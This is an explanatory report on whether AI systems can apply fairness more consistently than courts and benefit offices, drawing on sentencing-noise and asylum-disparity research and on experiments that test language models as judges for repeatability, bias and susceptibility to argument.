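# Can AI apply fairness more consistently than human institutions, and what would it have to measure?

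## The question and the terms it uses

People expect courts, benefit offices and employers to make fair decisions, but the officials who make them do not always agree with one another. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could take over some of this work, and in some places they already have. A common argument for using them is that a machine would judge everybody by the same criteria. This argument assumes that AI would be more consistent than people, and that people can define fairness exactly enough for a machine to apply or measure it. Consistency here means giving the same decision to cases that are the same in every respect that the standard being applied treats as relevant.

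A 2013 dispute over a British disability benefit shows how the two can differ. Emma Banks-Lowe, from Lancashire, applied for Disability Living Allowance for her identical twin sons, Arthur and Alfie, who were ten months old and had Down's syndrome. As HuffPost UK reported in *Disability Benefits Granted To One Down's Syndrome Twin*, she sent two forms with the same information, describing weekly hospital appointments, daily physiotherapy and a machine that monitored the boys' breathing at night. The Department for Work and Pensions awarded Arthur £76 a month and refused Alfie a couple of days later. The only explanation the family had received was that the officer who assessed Alfie thought he needed no more support than any other baby his age.

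Any program that looks only at the form, and always returns the same answer to the same form, would have decided both claims the same way, but it might have refused them both. The department pays the allowance for children who need a lot more help than others of their age, and somebody still has to settle how much "a lot more" is when every ten-month-old needs constant care. Two refusals would have removed the inconsistency and left the family £76 a month worse off. Whether the refusals would have been fair depends on whether the twins met the test and whether it is a good test for babies.

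The twins may not have been the same case. In Posability Magazine's *Mother's anger after officials grant one of her disabled identical twin sons*, Banks-Lowe says that Alfie has more problems than his brother because his eyesight is bad. That makes the decision to refuse him harder to defend, but it also means that matching forms can describe children who differ. The disability charity Scope thought that either someone had made a mistake or different assessors were judging cases differently. Both would count as noise, the unwanted variation between decisions that ought to be identical.

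### The machines and the institutions

"Non-human intelligence" could mean several things that work differently. The simplest is a system of hand-written rules. Since November 2025, Australia has used one, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to set the level of home-care funding an older person receives. A human assessor records the person's needs, then an algorithm applies section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 to the answers and assigns one of eight levels. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*, the health department objects to calling this "AI". The national audit office, in ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, calls it a "rules-based algorithm". They may be right about the term, but this report includes such systems because a fixed rule run by a computer is the clearest case of the consistency people hope for from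 machines.

A statistical risk score uses weights that its designers estimate from past cases. The Public Safety Assessment, which some American courts use before trial, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record to score the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from one to six. A judge then reads the scores and decides whether to release the defendant.

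A language model is an AI system trained on text. It can read a written description of a case and write a decision with reasons. Given the twins' forms, the hospital letters and the benefit regulations, it could draft the letter the family was waiting for. Rule systems and risk scores both need someone to enter a person's circumstances into fixed fields first. A language model can use the file as it stands, including facts that no form asks for, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will give the same answer twice.

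The human side of the comparison is an institution, of which a single official is only one part. The officer who refused Alfie worked in a department that promised to check both claims, and the family could ask it to look again or could appeal. Most benefit appeals go to a First-tier Tribunal. Disability Rights UK explains that these tribunals set no precedent, but the Upper Tribunal and the higher courts do, so a point of law settled there for one claimant applies to others. Criminal courts have sentencing guidelines. A legislature can change the rules that all of these bodies follow, and its members can be voted out.

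These layers are weak at catching inconsistency, because an appeal corrects only mistakes that someone has noticed, and people rarely see how an office decided their neighbour's claim. Banks-Lowe noticed because she had two sons. She worried that the same thing could happen to children from separate families, in which case probably nobody would know.

AI systems also operate within institutions. In Australia, the assessors who fill in the tool are not allowed to move a person from level 3 to level 4 when they disagree with the result, but people can still ask for a review. The Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while people withdrew another 215 requests and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed well over half of the decisions they ruled on, but this is a poor guide to the overall error rate because people who are content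 with a decision do not ask for a review. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed a letter calling for human oversight, and a bill to restore the assessors' power to override the result is before the Senate. The consistency of the Australian arrangement depends on the assessors and reviewers as well as the algorithm. A fair comparison between AI and human institutions should therefore cover each whole system, including any audits of the model and any appeals above the official or court.

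Whether a legislature should allow the exchange at all is a separate matter. Lord Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, calls whether AI can or should replace human lawyers and judges "the democratic question". He distinguishes this from whether AI is useful to them, and thinks it is already fairly clear that it is.

### Rules, standards and kinds of fairness

Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes its conditions in advance, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, from a standard, which leaves its application to judgment, such as a requirement to drive reasonably. The phrase "fairness standard" is looser and covers any criterion of fairness, whether rule or standard. The test for Disability Living Allowance, which uses the phrase "a lot more help", is a standard. Section 81-10 is a rule, or a long set of them. Both forms require judgment, but officials exercise it once when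 they draft a rule, while an officer applying a standard exercises it in every case.

The easiest way to make a computer consistent is therefore to replace a standard with a rule, but this changes the norm as well as the decision-maker. If the allowance went to every child with more than forty hospital visits a year, a machine or a clerk could apply the test perfectly. The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI's efficiency and apparent impartiality to push courts away from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, and towards "codified justice". Anyone who finds that a machine is more consistent than the officials it replaced has to check whether both applied the same norm.

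Formal justice requires that like cases be treated alike, whatever the content of the rule. An office that refused the allowance to all left-handed children, without exception, would meet this requirement. Substantive fairness concerns whether the rule or its outcome is itself fair, and the left-handed rule is not. Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, is a real example of the difference. It averaged people's yearly income over fortnights and raised debts based on the result, a method with no basis in law. Applying that method evenly to hundreds of thousands of people did not make it any fairer. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* places the scheme in a series of Australian programs that promised something "more consistent, efficient and fair" than human judgment, which assumed that the three qualities came together.

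Procedural fairness is about how someone reaches a decision, and it includes a hearing, reasons and an impartial decider. For example, under the reasoning in *TS v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, if a tribunal declines to renew the award of a claimant who says his condition is the same or worse, it must briefly explain why, unless its findings make the reason reasonably obvious. It may still view the evidence differently from its predecessor. The law here tolerates some inconsistency, provided that the claimant can understand it.

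The Australian tool has been criticised mainly on this ground. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman objected that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they thought clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how the answers produce the result. The investigation did not test whether the classifications were clinically correct, so the tool may be accurate. Even if it is, a person who cannot find out why she is at level 3, or get anyone to reconsider it, has grounds for complaint.

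### One concept and many conceptions

People who disagree about what is fair usually still share a concept of fairness. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People with opposed views can agree that institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. This shared concept leaves open which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper, and a conception specifies both. For example, one parent may think it fair to divide a benefit budget equally among disabled children, while another may think it fair to give most to the child who needs most. Both accept that the office allocating the budget should not be arbitrary.

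In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin used the distinction between a concept and a conception to explain what someone does when giving an instruction. He imagined telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He would have examples of unfairness in mind, but he would accept that his children might later persuade him that an example was wrong, because he had asked them to follow the concept of fairness and not his own conception of it. If he had told them to follow his conception, his examples would have settled what counted as unfair.

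Anyone who instructs a machine faces the same choice. The drafters of section 81-10 specified a conception of fairness, so the algorithm only has to apply it. Someone who tells a language model to "decide fairly" has supplied only the concept, so the model's answers will reflect a conception that came from its training and that nobody may have chosen.

Argument may never settle which conception of fairness is right. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, describes fairness, justice and equality as essentially contested concepts, meaning that their proper use is a matter of continuing, reasonable dispute. The chapter starts from one interpretation, fairness as non-arbitrariness, but expressly does not present it as decisive. This is a sensible starting point because it stays close to what Rawls thought everyone shared, but for the same reason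 it decides few cases. For example, the officer who refused Alfie would presumably have denied being arbitrary.

### The hopeful and the sceptical position

The barrister Zoe McCallum argued for AI judges in a debate speech at a media law conference in 2026, published by Inforrm as *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026). She was speaking for the motion and presented the speech as the words of the AI model Claude, and the text carries a warning that the views may not be her own. Her main argument is that an AI judge could train on every case in every legal database, recall all of it, and so be more consistent than any human on both law and facts, and that it would not have bad mornings. She answers the objection that AI is biased by saying that developers can train a model on whatever range of perspectives they choose, whereas 70% of judges in England and Wales are former barristers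 and the share who are Black has risen from 1.4% to 1.6% in ten years.

The argument about bias is better than the one about recall. The judgments in those databases conflict within countries, and even more between them. A machine with access to all of them still needs a way to choose which to follow.

Some officials believe that AI can apply fairness more consistently than human institutions, and have acted on that belief. In talking points from late 2025, published in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), Australian officials explained that they had limited assessors' power to override the algorithm partly "to ensure consistent and equitable outcomes for clients". The limit clearly helps make outcomes consistent, but it helps make them equitable only if the algorithm puts people at the right level to begin with.

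Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, opposes replacing human judges with AI. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his view that nobody can reduce judging to analytical logic, because a judge's impressions and "moral and emotional response" are part of doing it well. On this view, a machine that left them out would consistently miss part of good judging. He adds that people will not accept an adverse decision from a machine as readily as from a human.

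That last point is a prediction about the public, and other judges are less sure of it. The Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice in England and Wales, once said that people would never accept machines making emotional or empathetic decisions about their lives. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, he called that statement perhaps too unequivocal and conceded that some people might prefer a machine in order to take the emotion out of a child custody dispute. Public acceptance would not settle the matter, because, as The Nation (2026) points out in a feature on robot judges, making people feel they have had justice is different from giving it to them. A lecture from the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) proposes a compromise in which machines would decide cases only with the parties' fully informed consent. This would work well enough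 for two companies in a contract dispute, but it is less clear what consent would mean when one party is a claimant and the other is the department that runs the machine.

The more serious sceptical argument is that people sense differences between cases that they cannot name or give as a reason. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) makes it in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a short reply to McCallum's speech. If he is right, some apparent inconsistency on paper is an official responding to something real that the file left out. This surely happens, but nobody can check a difference that nobody can name, and from the outside a decision based on one looks the same as prejudice or chance. Perhaps Alfie's assessor noticed something in his claim that Arthur's missed, but the family had no way to find out, and a tribunal would have none either.

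## Consistency, and how far human institutions achieve it

The twins' letters could have come from two officers with different views about babies, or from one officer on two different days. The family couldn't tell which from the letters, but the two faults need different fixes. People use "consistency" to mean at least four things, and an institution can be good at one of them and bad at the rest.

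### Four kinds of consistency

Repeatability means a decision-maker who gets the same file twice gives the same answer twice. Invariance means the answer stays the same when a detail that should not matter changes, such as the applicant's name or the hour of the hearing. Agreement means different decision-makers give the same answer to the same file. Coherence means a whole body of decisions fits together under common principles, so that a person who stole more doesn't get a lighter sentence for no reason.

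Each kind of consistency can hold without the others. A judge who always adds a year for defendants with foreign names is repeatable but not invariant. If every judge in the country does this, they also agree. Two judges may each use a coherent scale of sentences but disagree about every case because one scale is twice as long as the other. Judges could also agree on an incoherent scale, with longer terms for small frauds than for large ones. A school that fills its last places by lottery among equally qualified children follows a single principle and ignores the children's names, but it would pick different children if it ran the draw again.

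Most research on human judges measures whether they agree with each other. It is harder to test whether one judge would give the same answer twice, because people who recognise a case tend to repeat their earlier answer. When they don't recognise it, they can be inconsistent. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) describes a major American wine competition where the experts tasted the same wines twice and gave only 18% of them the same score.

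### Bias, level noise and pattern noise

Statisticians divide the error in a set of judgments of one case into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the distance between the average judgment and the right answer, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, roughly their typical distance from their average. Suppose the right sentence for a robbery is five years, and one judge gives six and another gives ten. Their average is eight, so the bias is three years, and each is two years from the average, so the noise is two. Their errors are one year and five years, and the squares of those errors average 13, which is the bias squared (9) plus the noise squared (4). This holds for any set of judgments because deviations from an average sum to zero, so the term that mixes bias with noise disappears.

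A machine that always gave eight years would reduce the error from 13 to 9, but an equally consistent machine that always gave nine years would raise it to 16. The equation gives equal weight to bias and noise of the same size. Slides from the National Academies illustrate this with two sets of estimates, one with a bias of 3.16 and no noise, and the other with noise of 3.16 and no bias. Removing noise is therefore a gain, but only if the bias does not grow in the process.

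Real sentencing has no agreed right answer, so nobody can calculate the bias directly. Noise, which is how far judges disagree, is easier to measure because it requires only the judgments themselves. Since measuring it doesn't involve deciding what a fair sentence would be, the result can't show whether the sentences are fair.

The best-known measurement comes from interviews with American federal judges in the autumn of 1979. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, gave the judges sixteen invented cases of bank robbery or fraud and asked what sentence each offender should serve. One robber was aged between 18 and 24, had no record and had pleaded guilty. This offender was an accomplice who followed others in a robbery that took less than $1,000 and in which a victim was seriously injured. The analysis covers 3,328 sentences set by 208 judges.

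*Noise* gives the average sentence as 7.0 years and the standard deviation for a typical case as 3.4 years. If the sentences follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random would differ by 3.8 years on the same case, on average. The book calls this total spread system noise and splits it again:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from some judges being harsher on average than others. The judges' personal averages had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. Pattern noise is the remainder, and comes from judges ranking the cases differently. In the book's example, the average sentence for one case was 3.7 years, and one judge's average over all sixteen cases was two years below the other judges'. His leniency alone would predict a sentence of 1.7 years for that case, but he gave four years, which was unusually severe for him.

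Pattern noise also comes to about 2.4 years, since 2.4² plus 2.4² is roughly 3.4². Because the squares add up, a court that corrected perfectly for each judge's general severity would reduce the noise only from 3.4 years to 2.4. Some of the remaining noise is occasion noise, the book's term for the same judge reacting differently on different days. The study could not measure it separately because each judge saw each case only once.

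The original paper's variance table seems to imply an even wider spread than the book's 3.4 years. The standard deviation is about 4.3 years if we add the variation that Clancy and colleagues attribute to judges and to interactions, then divide by the number of sentences. A few of those interactions may be between features of the cases, which would not count as noise, but the book's figure could well be low. In the same table, the facts of the case account for 45% of the variation in prison terms and the judge's general severity for 21%. For time under supervision, the facts account for 1% and the judge for 55%.

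It is debatable whether real courts are noisier than this. Clancy and colleagues conceded that judges normally have more than seven facts on a card, and that more information might bring them closer together. *Noise* argues that extra information instead gives judges more to disagree about, and that comparing sixteen tidy cases in one sitting makes consistency easier. The interviews are also nearly fifty years old, but the University of Cambridge describes much more recent work by a doctoral student, Uhl, and Justin Pickett, who again found that judges gave very different sentences in identical cases.

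### Asylum and the random assignment of judges

Asylum cases differ, so a judge who refuses more claims than her colleagues may have seen weaker ones. But if a court assigns enough cases at random, every judge gets about the same mix, and the strength of the claims cannot explain a large gap between two judges' grant rates. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* compares random assignment to a drug trial in which the applicants are the patients and the judges are the treatments.

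*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this reasoning to the American asylum system, using about 133,000 decisions by asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68%. In 2008, GAO, Congress's audit office, used statistical controls and still found large gaps. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied on their own initiative were at least four times as likely to win asylum before the most generous judge as before the least generous.

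In New York in 2007, one judge refused 91.6% of asylum claims and another refused 9.5%, according to TRAC, which collects government records. The range has barely changed since. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) gives grant rates from 2.6% to 92.4% for judges in the same court, and from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco. These are the most extreme pairs, and the figures cover six years in which grant rates fell everywhere, so two judges who served in different years would look further apart than they are. But large gaps also appear between judges with similar workloads. According to TRAC, between October 2020 and June 2026 one San Francisco judge refused 2.0% of 1,187 claims, while a colleague refused 48.8% of 1,166.

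Grant rates also probably understate how much judges disagree about individual refugees. Two judges who each grant half their claims could still disagree about every case. In the terms of the sentencing study, comparing grant rates measures level noise but not pattern noise.

### The order and timing of cases

Random assignment also lets researchers test invariance. An experimenter can change an irrelevant detail on purpose, as Klerman and Spamann did with federal judges, but in the ordinary work of a court some irrelevant details vary without an experiment, such as which case the judge heard just before.

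In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Chen, Moskowitz and Shue examined 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 judges. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance evens itself out quickly, so that a run of heads makes tails more likely. A judge who believed this about asylum claims would expect a weak claim after a strong one. The researchers estimated that judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant a claim if they had granted the previous one, and up to 3.3 points less likely in some groups of cases, controlling for the judge's last five decisions, recent grants by other judges in the court, the applicant's nationality and other facts. The effect was larger among judges who granted about half their claims, and after a run of similar decisions.

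This is a real but small failure of invariance. The effect reverses about two decisions in a thousand, according to the paper's formula and the overall grant rate of 29%, and about two in a hundred in the groups where it is strongest. An applicant's outcome depends much more on which judge she gets than on who goes before her. The cause is uncertain, because the researchers could not rule out that judges were contrasting each applicant with the last one, which would produce the same pattern without any belief about luck.

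The more famous result about timing is less secure. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, nearly none by the end, and about 65% again after a food break. People have cited this ever since as proof that hunger affects judges' decisions. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, who tend to do worse, usually came last before a break, so the falling grant rate might reflect the order of cases rather than hunger. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took this into account. Still, hunger alone seems unlikely to explain such a steep fall, and the study is weak support for replacing human decision-makers with AI.

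This objection applies less to the asylum study because immigration judges generally take cases in the order they were filed. Any remaining clusters of strong or weak claims should also make neighbouring decisions more alike, which would push the results the other way.

### Guidelines, precedent and appeal

The federal judge Marvin Frankel campaigned in the 1970s against the disparity in sentences between judges. At that time, according to *Inter-Judge Disparities After Booker* (Yang, 2025), a defendant who got three years from one judge might have got twenty from another. Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, and guidelines followed in 1987. Guideline systems typically use a limited number of facts about the offence and the offender to set a sentencing range. According to *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*, no American system was more restrictive than the federal one.

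The sentencing guidelines narrowed the gap between judges, though not by much. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges with similar caseloads and estimated that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap shrank more in percentage terms than in months because the average sentence rose, from about 29 months to about 35 on these figures. The estimates leave out parole, which may already have evened out the time people actually served before the guidelines.

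The gap of 4.9 months is much smaller than the 3.8 years found in the interviews, partly because the invented cases carried long sentences and partly because Anderson and colleagues compared averages over whole caseloads. If a judge is harsh on fraud and lenient on robbery, the two tend to cancel out in the average, but the people sentenced still receive the harsh or lenient sentences. The method is therefore good at detecting a change in level noise but can barely detect pattern noise. This may be part of why, more than ten years after the Act, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback reported no consensus on whether the guidelines had reduced unwarranted disparity.

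In 2005 the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the recommended range but no longer had to stay within it. Advisory guidelines seem to be less effective than mandatory ones. *Sentence Noise and Decision Hygiene*, an article from SADO, Michigan's public defenders for appeals, cites a comparison of sentencing before and after *Booker* as evidence of this. A separate TRAC analysis of federal sentences found significant unexplained differences between judges in the same office in at least three-quarters of the federal district courts.

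Guidelines also cannot remove an error that judges share. *Noise* points out that the commission that drafted the federal guidelines started from average past practice. This makes sense only if the average was about right. If judges on the whole had been too hard on one kind of defendant, mandatory ranges based on those sentences would keep the error and apply it more consistently.

Precedent improves coherence more than agreement, by making two similar cases a month apart less likely to come out differently. Its effect on the spread is hard to measure because courts seldom switch it on or off, as Congress did with the guidelines. It probably does little in asylum cases, where much depends on whether the judge believes the applicant, which no earlier case can settle. Judges also need access to earlier decisions, but when Ramji-Nogales and colleagues wrote, the Board of Immigration Appeals,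 which hears appeals from the immigration courts, did not publish most of its asylum decisions, even in redacted form.

Appeals did not reliably correct extreme decisions, because the appeal courts also disagreed with one another. An applicant's chances therefore depended on which court heard the appeal. For applicants from the same fifteen countries, one federal appeals court was about twelve times as likely as another to send a case back for reconsideration. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues mention a man who had been tortured and nearly executed before he fled to the United States. His case went to the immigration judge with the lowest grant rate in her court, then to a single member of the Board, and then to the appeals court that sent back the fewest cases. He lost at every stage and had to return to Africa, where he was nearly murdered again.

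The government that appoints immigration judges has been the most powerful influence on them in recent years. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 judges were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, or 38% of those in post at the end of 2024. In June 2026 judges refused 94% of claims, whereas earlier in the Biden presidency they had granted more than half. New appointments do not explain all of the fall in grants, which began under Biden. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout the six years from 2021 to 2026, three-quarters now refuse a larger share than they did in 2021, by 33 percentage points on average. The mix of applicants and the policies that judges must follow have also changed. Judges who refuse nearly everyone have little room to disagree, so the judges of 2026 may well agree with one another more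 than those of 2021 did. That agreement does not help a refugee whose claim would have succeeded in 2021 and fails now.

### Disagreement that may be legitimate

Many judges would reply that some of this variation is not noise, because the law does not always require identical decisions. Stephen Downes makes one version of this argument when he points out that people respond to things the file leaves out. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) divide a judge's information into recorded facts, case-specific facts missing from the data (such as remorse or a gang tattoo), and noise (such as fatigue).

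Unrecorded facts may justify an individual decision, but they do not explain the findings above. The judges in the 1979 interviews all read the same cards, so none could have seen remorse that the others missed. In the asylum courts, random assignment should give every judge a similar share of applicants whose honesty shows only in person, so it is very unlikely that nearly all the truthful Colombians in Miami went to one judge.

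A better version of the reply is that judges disagree about what punishment is for, and the law lets them. Clancy and colleagues asked about a hundred judges their main aim in sentencing the young accomplice in the bank robbery. Deterring other people was the aim of 39%, rehabilitating him of 25%, and deterring him in particular of 18%, while the rest chose retribution or keeping him off the streets. These are all respectable aims, and they lead to different sentences. A judge who hopes to rehabilitate a 20-year-old isn't wrong to give him less time than a colleague who wants to deter other robbers would. TRAC, which published the figures on unexplained differences, also cautions that judges need enough discretion to consider all the circumstances of a case, and that no set of rules can replace that discretion.

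Even so, if the aim of a sentence is open to reasonable dispute, a random draw is an odd way to settle it. The young robber gets whichever aim his judge prefers rather than a considered compromise between deterrence and rehabilitation. A legislature could choose one aim, or rank them, and much of the disagreement would then become error that an appeal court could correct. Until it does, calling the whole 3.4 years noise assumes that each case has one right sentence, which the judges dispute.

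The reply is much weaker for asylum, because Congress set a single test and did not leave judges to choose the purpose of the law. The test is whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution on certain grounds. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected experienced judges to differ a little over how it applies to a truthful applicant, and somewhat more over who is telling the truth. Such honest disagreement might explain why one judge grants 40% of claims and another grants 55%, but it is hard to see how it could explain a gap between 5% and 88%.

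## How consistently AI systems decide cases

A rule system such as Australia's care tool always gives the same level of funding for the same answers, so its consistency on repeated runs doesn't need testing. A language model can reach different decisions on the same file because it normally picks each next word partly at random from the likely ones. Researchers have therefore tested language models much as they test judges, by running a case again or by changing a detail that should not matter. The results range from perfect consistency to roughly chance, depending on the model and the case.

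### A car accident in eight versions

The most direct comparison of a language model with working judges uses a question about a car accident. Klerman and Spamann wrote the case for 61 American federal judges, who decided it in 2017 and 2018. In the case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court has already valued her pain, scars and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies, and Parker would receive $500,000 more under Nebraska's.

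Klerman and Spamann varied three things. First, they told some judges that they sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. They told the others that they sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. Second, either the accident happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse, so the rule and the standard always gave opposite answers. Third, they made either Parker or the driver more likeable by adding legally irrelevant details, such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide one of the eight resulting versions.

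In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each version of the same documents to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, 25 times. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 followed the law as Klerman and Spamann had defined it, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more likeable party to a statistically significant degree.

| | Wyoming (rule) | South Dakota (standard) | Overall |
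|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 10 of 13 | 22 of 48 | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The overall figure makes the judges look slightly worse relative to GPT-5 than they should, because most of them received the South Dakota standard, while GPT-5 received the rule and the standard equally often. If the two states counted equally, the judges would have followed the law about 61% of the time.

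Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard has one right answer. The legal guide South Dakota follows lists several connections for a court to weigh, including the place of the injury. It describes the state where both parties live only as "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the friends rented the car there, the accident happened there and Parker was treated there. The judge thought it trivial by comparison that both friends lived in Nebraska. If the standard permits that reading, the fairest comparison is in Wyoming, where three of the thirteen judges departed from a clear rule and GPT-5 never did. Thirteen judges are too few to show how large the gap is.

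Still, many of the South Dakota decisions were probably mistakes rather than alternative readings. The driver moves to another state after the accident, but the legal test depends on where people lived when it happened. Of the 26 judges who departed from the designers' answer in South Dakota, 14 reasoned that the two friends lived in different states. A judge with no clerk and less than an hour could easily make this mistake, but real courts have more time and help.

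Other departures may have been deliberate. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the designers' reading of the law required it in 46%. In Wyoming, two judges used a public policy exception to avoid the cap when the rule required it. Posner and Saran suggest that judges who read about a disfigured woman wanted her to receive full compensation, whichever party was more likeable. They add that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages of this kind, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment. The sample is too small to establish statistically that the judges were averse to the cap. If they were, their aversion was a bias by the standard of the formal law, though some lawyers would consider it just.

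An older model, GPT-4o, showed a similar aversion. It followed the law in 90% of runs, and all 21 of its errors came in South Dakota, where it chose Nebraska's law instead of Kansas's. In seven of those errors, it mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. Seventeen judges made the same choice in the same situation, but none mentioned the cap. It may not have influenced them, or they may have known not to put it in writing. GPT-4o also confused where the friends lived before and after the accident about as often as the judges did.

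Posner and Saran tried several other models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's score of 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50%. None of them favoured the likeable party. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the state where the friends lived, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. It was as consistent as GPT-5, so a court that tested only for consistency would have approved it.

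Posner and Saran accept that running GPT-5 25 times is closer to asking one person the same question repeatedly than to asking 25 judges. GPT-5's 100% comes from one system repeating its own answers, while the judges' 52% reflects disagreement between people. If every court in a country used that system, the courts would decide the same case the same way, but they would also make the same mistakes. For that reason, an appeal to a second copy of GPT-4.1 in Wyoming would have been useless.

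An earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had written for 31 federal judges. The defendant was a general who had supplied an army that attacked civilians. In some versions he regretted the violence and later joined a reconciliation commission, and in others he ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent supported either upholding his conviction or reversing it. The judges gave the precedent little weight and tended to favour the remorseful general, although remorse was irrelevant to the legal question. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the remorse, as law students had done in the same experiment. Attempts to prompt it to decide like an experienced judge failed.

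These two studies are good evidence that language models can ignore some personal details that influence people, or at least influenced judges in the war crimes case. They are weaker evidence about details such as sex or race, which neither experiment varied separately, so a model that ignores whether a man is a paramedic may still respond to his name.

### Appeals on which the judges split

For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose cases without an agreed answer: fifteen appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, some of them using the same model with different amounts of reasoning before answering. Each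 judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, and named a winner.

In a follow-up test, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in which the parties and their arguments appeared. Large commercial models were the most consistent, with the winner changing in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-nano, a small model with its reasoning set to the minimum, was the least consistent. Its winner changed in 58% of trials, which is no better than choosing at random, since that would change the winner half the time.

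Some models leaned towards one position. Mistral Small, for example, chose the party presented first only 35% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose the first party in 51% of trials, so it had almost no position bias, but its decisions were mostly noise. An audit that counted only how often each position won would have missed that noise.

Some of the changes would have happened without reordering the arguments, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. To measure this, Suttle and Lillis asked the models to decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments, and recorded how often each gave its most common answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning budget did so 92% of the time. Pairs of runs from such a model would disagree 8% to 15% of the time, depending on whether the inconsistency is concentrated in a few cases or spread over all of them. Gemini's decision changed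 in 11% of swaps, which is within that range, so the order may have had no effect on it. The equivalent set-up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time, which implies that pairs of runs would disagree only 3% to 6% of the time. Its decision changed in 18% of swaps, so the order clearly affected it. This comparison is rough because the repeated runs contained no arguments and the swapped ones did.

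The quality of the advocate mattered more than the order. Each advocate argued for both sides across the trials, so a judge that responded only to the merits should have let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half as

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates who met n times. If one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other 25, the result is 0.25, which is how far the stronger advocate's 75% lies above 50%. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing the figure ranged from 63% to just over 90%, and for the large commercial models it was between about 66% and 79%.

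A good judge should respond to good arguments, so outcomes should depend partly on the advocate. An advocate who notices a point that the other side missed improves the decision. To test whether the stronger advocates were winning this way, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real appeal, which should have helped the weaker ones catch up. The summary made little difference, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This suggests that the stronger advocates won mainly by arguing the same points more effectively. Human judges also respond to good advocacy, but the experiment included none for comparison.

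Low persuadability can also be misleading. GPT-5-nano at its minimum setting was among the least persuadable judges, but the order test shows that it decided almost at random. It probably could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker one.

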